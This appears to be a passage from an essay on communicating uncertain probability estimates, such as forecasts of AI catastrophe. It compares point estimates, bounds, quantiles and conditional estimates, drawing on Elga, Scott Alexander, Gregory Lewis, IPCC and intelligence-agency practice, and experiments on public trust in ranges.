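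The rule also ignores most of the range. In the safeguard example, a government following the rule buys whenever the upper probability is above 1%, so bounds of 0–1.1% lead to the same decision as bounds of 2–30%. The decision then depends on the adviser's highest figure, which may be the one she finds hardest to justify.

The midpoint rule gives definite answers, but anyone who accepts it seems to have little reason to want bounds. With bounds of 10–80%, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45 to you. If your evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to support that price.

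None of this rules out reporting bounds. Elga's conclusion is about the beliefs of a perfectly rational person, and in a footnote he allows that some of these rules may suit people who fall short of that ideal. An adviser could use one figure for her own bets and still give a minister bounds, so he can see which decisions depend on her judgement.

### Stating the evidence separately

Scott Alexander thinks a single probability doesn't need to show how much its author knows. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he considers a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in either direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes he has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you which is which. The right probability for heads is 50% in all three cases, although you know much less about the third than about the first.

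Alexander compares this with ordinary speech, where people can give the same answer after very different amounts of thought or research. He answers "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does. The first answer rests on dozens of studies, the second on the fact that nobody has ever suggested it. Similarly, a leading philosopher of religion and a teenager might both say they aren't sure whether God exists. If you want to know how much thought lies behind an answer, you can ask.

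That works in conversation, but most people meet p(doom) figures in lists, where they can't ask anyone. So the person who gives a figure has to include the background, and whoever compiles the list has to keep that background with the figure.

Alexander also claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He argues that people find this absurd only because they do know things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. His coins don't quite support this claim. He assigned the labels for the unknown process arbitrarily, so you have no reason to favour either, but "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't destroy the world" aren't interchangeable. Someone could also divide the possibilities into three or ten outcomes.

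Gregory Lewis accepts that readers need to know how firm an estimate is, but he thinks vagueness is a bad way to tell them. His example is a forecaster who gives a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan. To avoid seeming too sure, she might say "roughly 10%" or "pretty unlikely". Rounding to 10% lowers her estimate by a sixth, an error that carries into every calculation that uses it, and people disagree widely about what probability "pretty unlikely" means. Lewis would have her say 12% and add that she would expect another five hours' work to change her estimate by six percentage points.

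Lewis estimates that rounding a percentage to the nearest ten loses half the information. This is right in the technical sense, since picking out one of 100 values takes about 6.6 bits and picking out one of ten takes about 3.3. A reader replied that the remaining half is much more valuable, and Lewis agreed. It usually matters more whether a risk is near 10% or near 60% than whether it is 10% or 12%. But for very small probabilities, rounding can remove everything of value. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI would become zero.

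Lewis also cites tests on real forecasts. Sorting forecasts into seven broad categories made even mediocre forecasters measurably less accurate. Rounding superforecasters' answers to the nearest ten percentage points also made them less accurate, but rounding to the nearest five did not. The extra precision must therefore have contained some information. But these forecasts could be scored against known outcomes, so the tests don't refute DiGiovanni, who doubts guesses that nobody can check.

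One reader worried that precise figures make people sound like experts when they aren't. If you tell someone in a pub that there is a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan, they may assume you have studied the country, even if you have only read an article about probabilities. Lewis replied that if listeners will fixate on whatever number they hear, you might as well give the one you think is most accurate. He also suggested saying "roughly 12%".

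The evidence suggests that the danger of people giving an exact figure too much weight may be smaller than it sounds. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (Dhami and Mandel) reports that people's first impressions of a speaker's knowledge and trustworthiness didn't depend on whether the speaker used words, an exact figure or a numerical range. But a listener might still give an exact figure too much weight without thinking the speaker an expert. People have long defended vague estimates in national security by saying that precise ones could bias analysts or decision makers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) reports that researchers had rarely tested that defence rigorously.

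Vagueness also protects the speaker. Dhami and Mandel point out that people who express probabilities in words can keep their credibility after a prediction fails. Very wide bounds offer similar protection, because almost no outcome would discredit an estimate of 0.1–30%. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that some scholars think national security officials are underconfident because their professional cultures discourage analytic risks. An adviser in such a culture may widen her bounds to protect her career, and a reader would mistake her caution for a lack of evidence.

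### One estimate in five formats

The forecaster's 6% probability of an AI catastrophe combines 3% if a research bottleneck exists and 15% if it doesn't. She could report this estimate in several ways.

| Format | Her report | What a reader can work out | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 6% | Her fair price for a single bet | How firm the figure is, and why |
| Point with resilience | 6%, but after a month's study there is a 65% chance it would be about 4% and a 35% chance it would be about 10% | Her fair price, and whether the study could change a decision | How she would respond to other evidence |
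| Quantiles | Median 3%, 90th percentile 15% | That the risk could be much higher than her median | Her fair price, and what separates 3% from 15% |
| Conditional estimates | 3% with the bottleneck, 15% without it, and a 75% chance that it exists | Her fair price, and the value of learning about the bottleneck | The effect of facts she hasn't listed |
| Bounds | 3–15% | Which decisions are the same throughout the range | How likely she thinks each end is |

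Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the risk is above 4%. Someone who reads the point estimate will take the precaution, but someone who reads the bounds won't know whether to, because 4% lies between them. The quantiles are worse, because a reader who treats the median as her estimate will wrongly reject the precaution.

Even a careful reader can't recover the 6% from those quantiles. If the risk is either 3% or 15%, the median and 90th percentile are the same whether the probability of 15% is 10%, 50% or anything in between, so her overall credence could be anything from 4.2% to 9%. She can easily fix this by also giving the mean.

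The conditional estimates keep the most information. A reader who thinks the bottleneck is only 50% likely can replace her 75% and get 9%. He can also see that it may be worth finding out whether the bottleneck exists before paying for the precaution. But the format takes longer to explain, and a newspaper may drop everything except the 15%. It also includes only the facts she lists, so she would still have to add any doubt about whether the bottleneck is the right thing to focus on.

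Bounds do badly here because they leave out the weights the forecaster gives the two cases. A forecaster who had no idea whether the bottleneck exists would have to invent a weight to give a point estimate, a median or a measure of resilience. She could instead report 3% with the bottleneck and 15% without it, and say that she has no view on which is more likely. This is better than reporting only "3–15%" because it also shows the reader what the bounds depend on.

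### Separate scales for probability and confidence

Some institutions have for years reported probability and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and another for confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Its reports can therefore distinguish a well-studied uncertainty from a poorly studied one.

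Readers often misinterpret the words in the IPCC's likelihood scale. Dhami and Mandel report that readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 28% of the time when they saw the words alone, and only 54% of the time when the numbers appeared beside them.

American intelligence agencies also tell analysts to separate probability from confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that the agencies' idea of confidence combines too many things, including the number of sources, the risk of deception and the strength of the analysts' inferences. In 2002, for example, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. This could have meant that the analysts thought it 90% likely, or that they thought it 60% likely and most of them agreed.

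Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single confidence level with answers to three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could change the estimate. The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the answers can differ. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why their estimates differed, Morell explained that the team trusted its methods after recent successes, while he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes over Iraq.

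Those two figures gave Obama a range and a reason to ask about it. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, though, Obama ordered the raid when he did because analysts had run out of ways to learn more. In autumn 2010 he had told them to keep looking. By spring 2011 further delay would have brought little new evidence and might have let the target escape. A range of 60–95% would not have shown this change, because it would have looked the same on both dates.

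Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 national security professionals at the National War College in August 2016 to test whether these distinctions affect decisions. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel. In the hostage scenario, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a particular compound. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment.

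Support for acting depended on the probability, the level of disagreement and whether the assessment could change. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether decision makers should gather more information first:

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
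| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When more investigation could change the assessment, participants wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more investigation probably couldn't change it, participants were noticeably more willing to wait if the analysts disagreed. This second result is questionable, since waiting has little value if nobody expects to learn anything.

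In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online each made ten political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed in consistent ways from question to question. For example, when they forecast whether Hillary Clinton would become president, they thought they had plenty of reliable evidence and were unlikely to change their minds, but also that reasonable people could disagree, and one pair of bounds can't express all three judgments.

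These were short surveys about imaginary or low-stakes choices, so the effect sizes may not carry over to real decisions. The first experiment also described confidence in words and never showed participants a range of probabilities, so it supports telling decision makers about the evidence but doesn't show that bounds are the best way to do it.

### Do ranges make people trust a figure less?

Officials sometimes give a single number because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

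In the first experiment, participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Across all four online experiments combined, the range reduced trust in the figure, but by much less than the sentence did.

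In a later experiment, some participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. They trusted the figure about as much as people who saw no range. Others read only that unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, and they trusted the figure about half a point less. Dhami and Mandel report that people prefer exact figures to ranges for food safety risks, and that policymakers have sometimes asked for exact figures. If these results hold for AI, an adviser who reports bounds should include a central estimate if she has one.

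Unemployment figures describe the present, whereas p(doom) is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of figure during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first showed 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10–34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding a sentence that said the figure was uncertain lowered trust in it by 0.26 points and slightly reduced trust in the source.

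They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either an estimate of recent daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Showing the range had no significant effect on trust in either figure. People who saw a range didn't consider the figures more uncertain than people who saw a single number did.

That last result is a problem for anyone who uses bounds to show how much evidence there is. van der Bles and colleagues found something similar when they gave different groups of people narrower and wider ranges for the same unemployment figure. The groups did not clearly differ in how uncertain they thought the figure was, even when one range was four times as wide as another. Participants may not have known whether a range was wide or narrow because they had nothing to compare it with.

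People also react differently to the same range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of the opposite.

These ranges all described quantities that someone could in principle count, such as jobs, deaths or hospital patients. Someone who hears "2–30%" for an AI catastrophe may not know whether the range describes one expert's doubts, a disagreement between experts or how much the risk depends on an unknown fact. An adviser can clarify this in one more sentence, for example by saying that the risk is 2% if current safety methods keep working on more capable systems and 30% if they don't.
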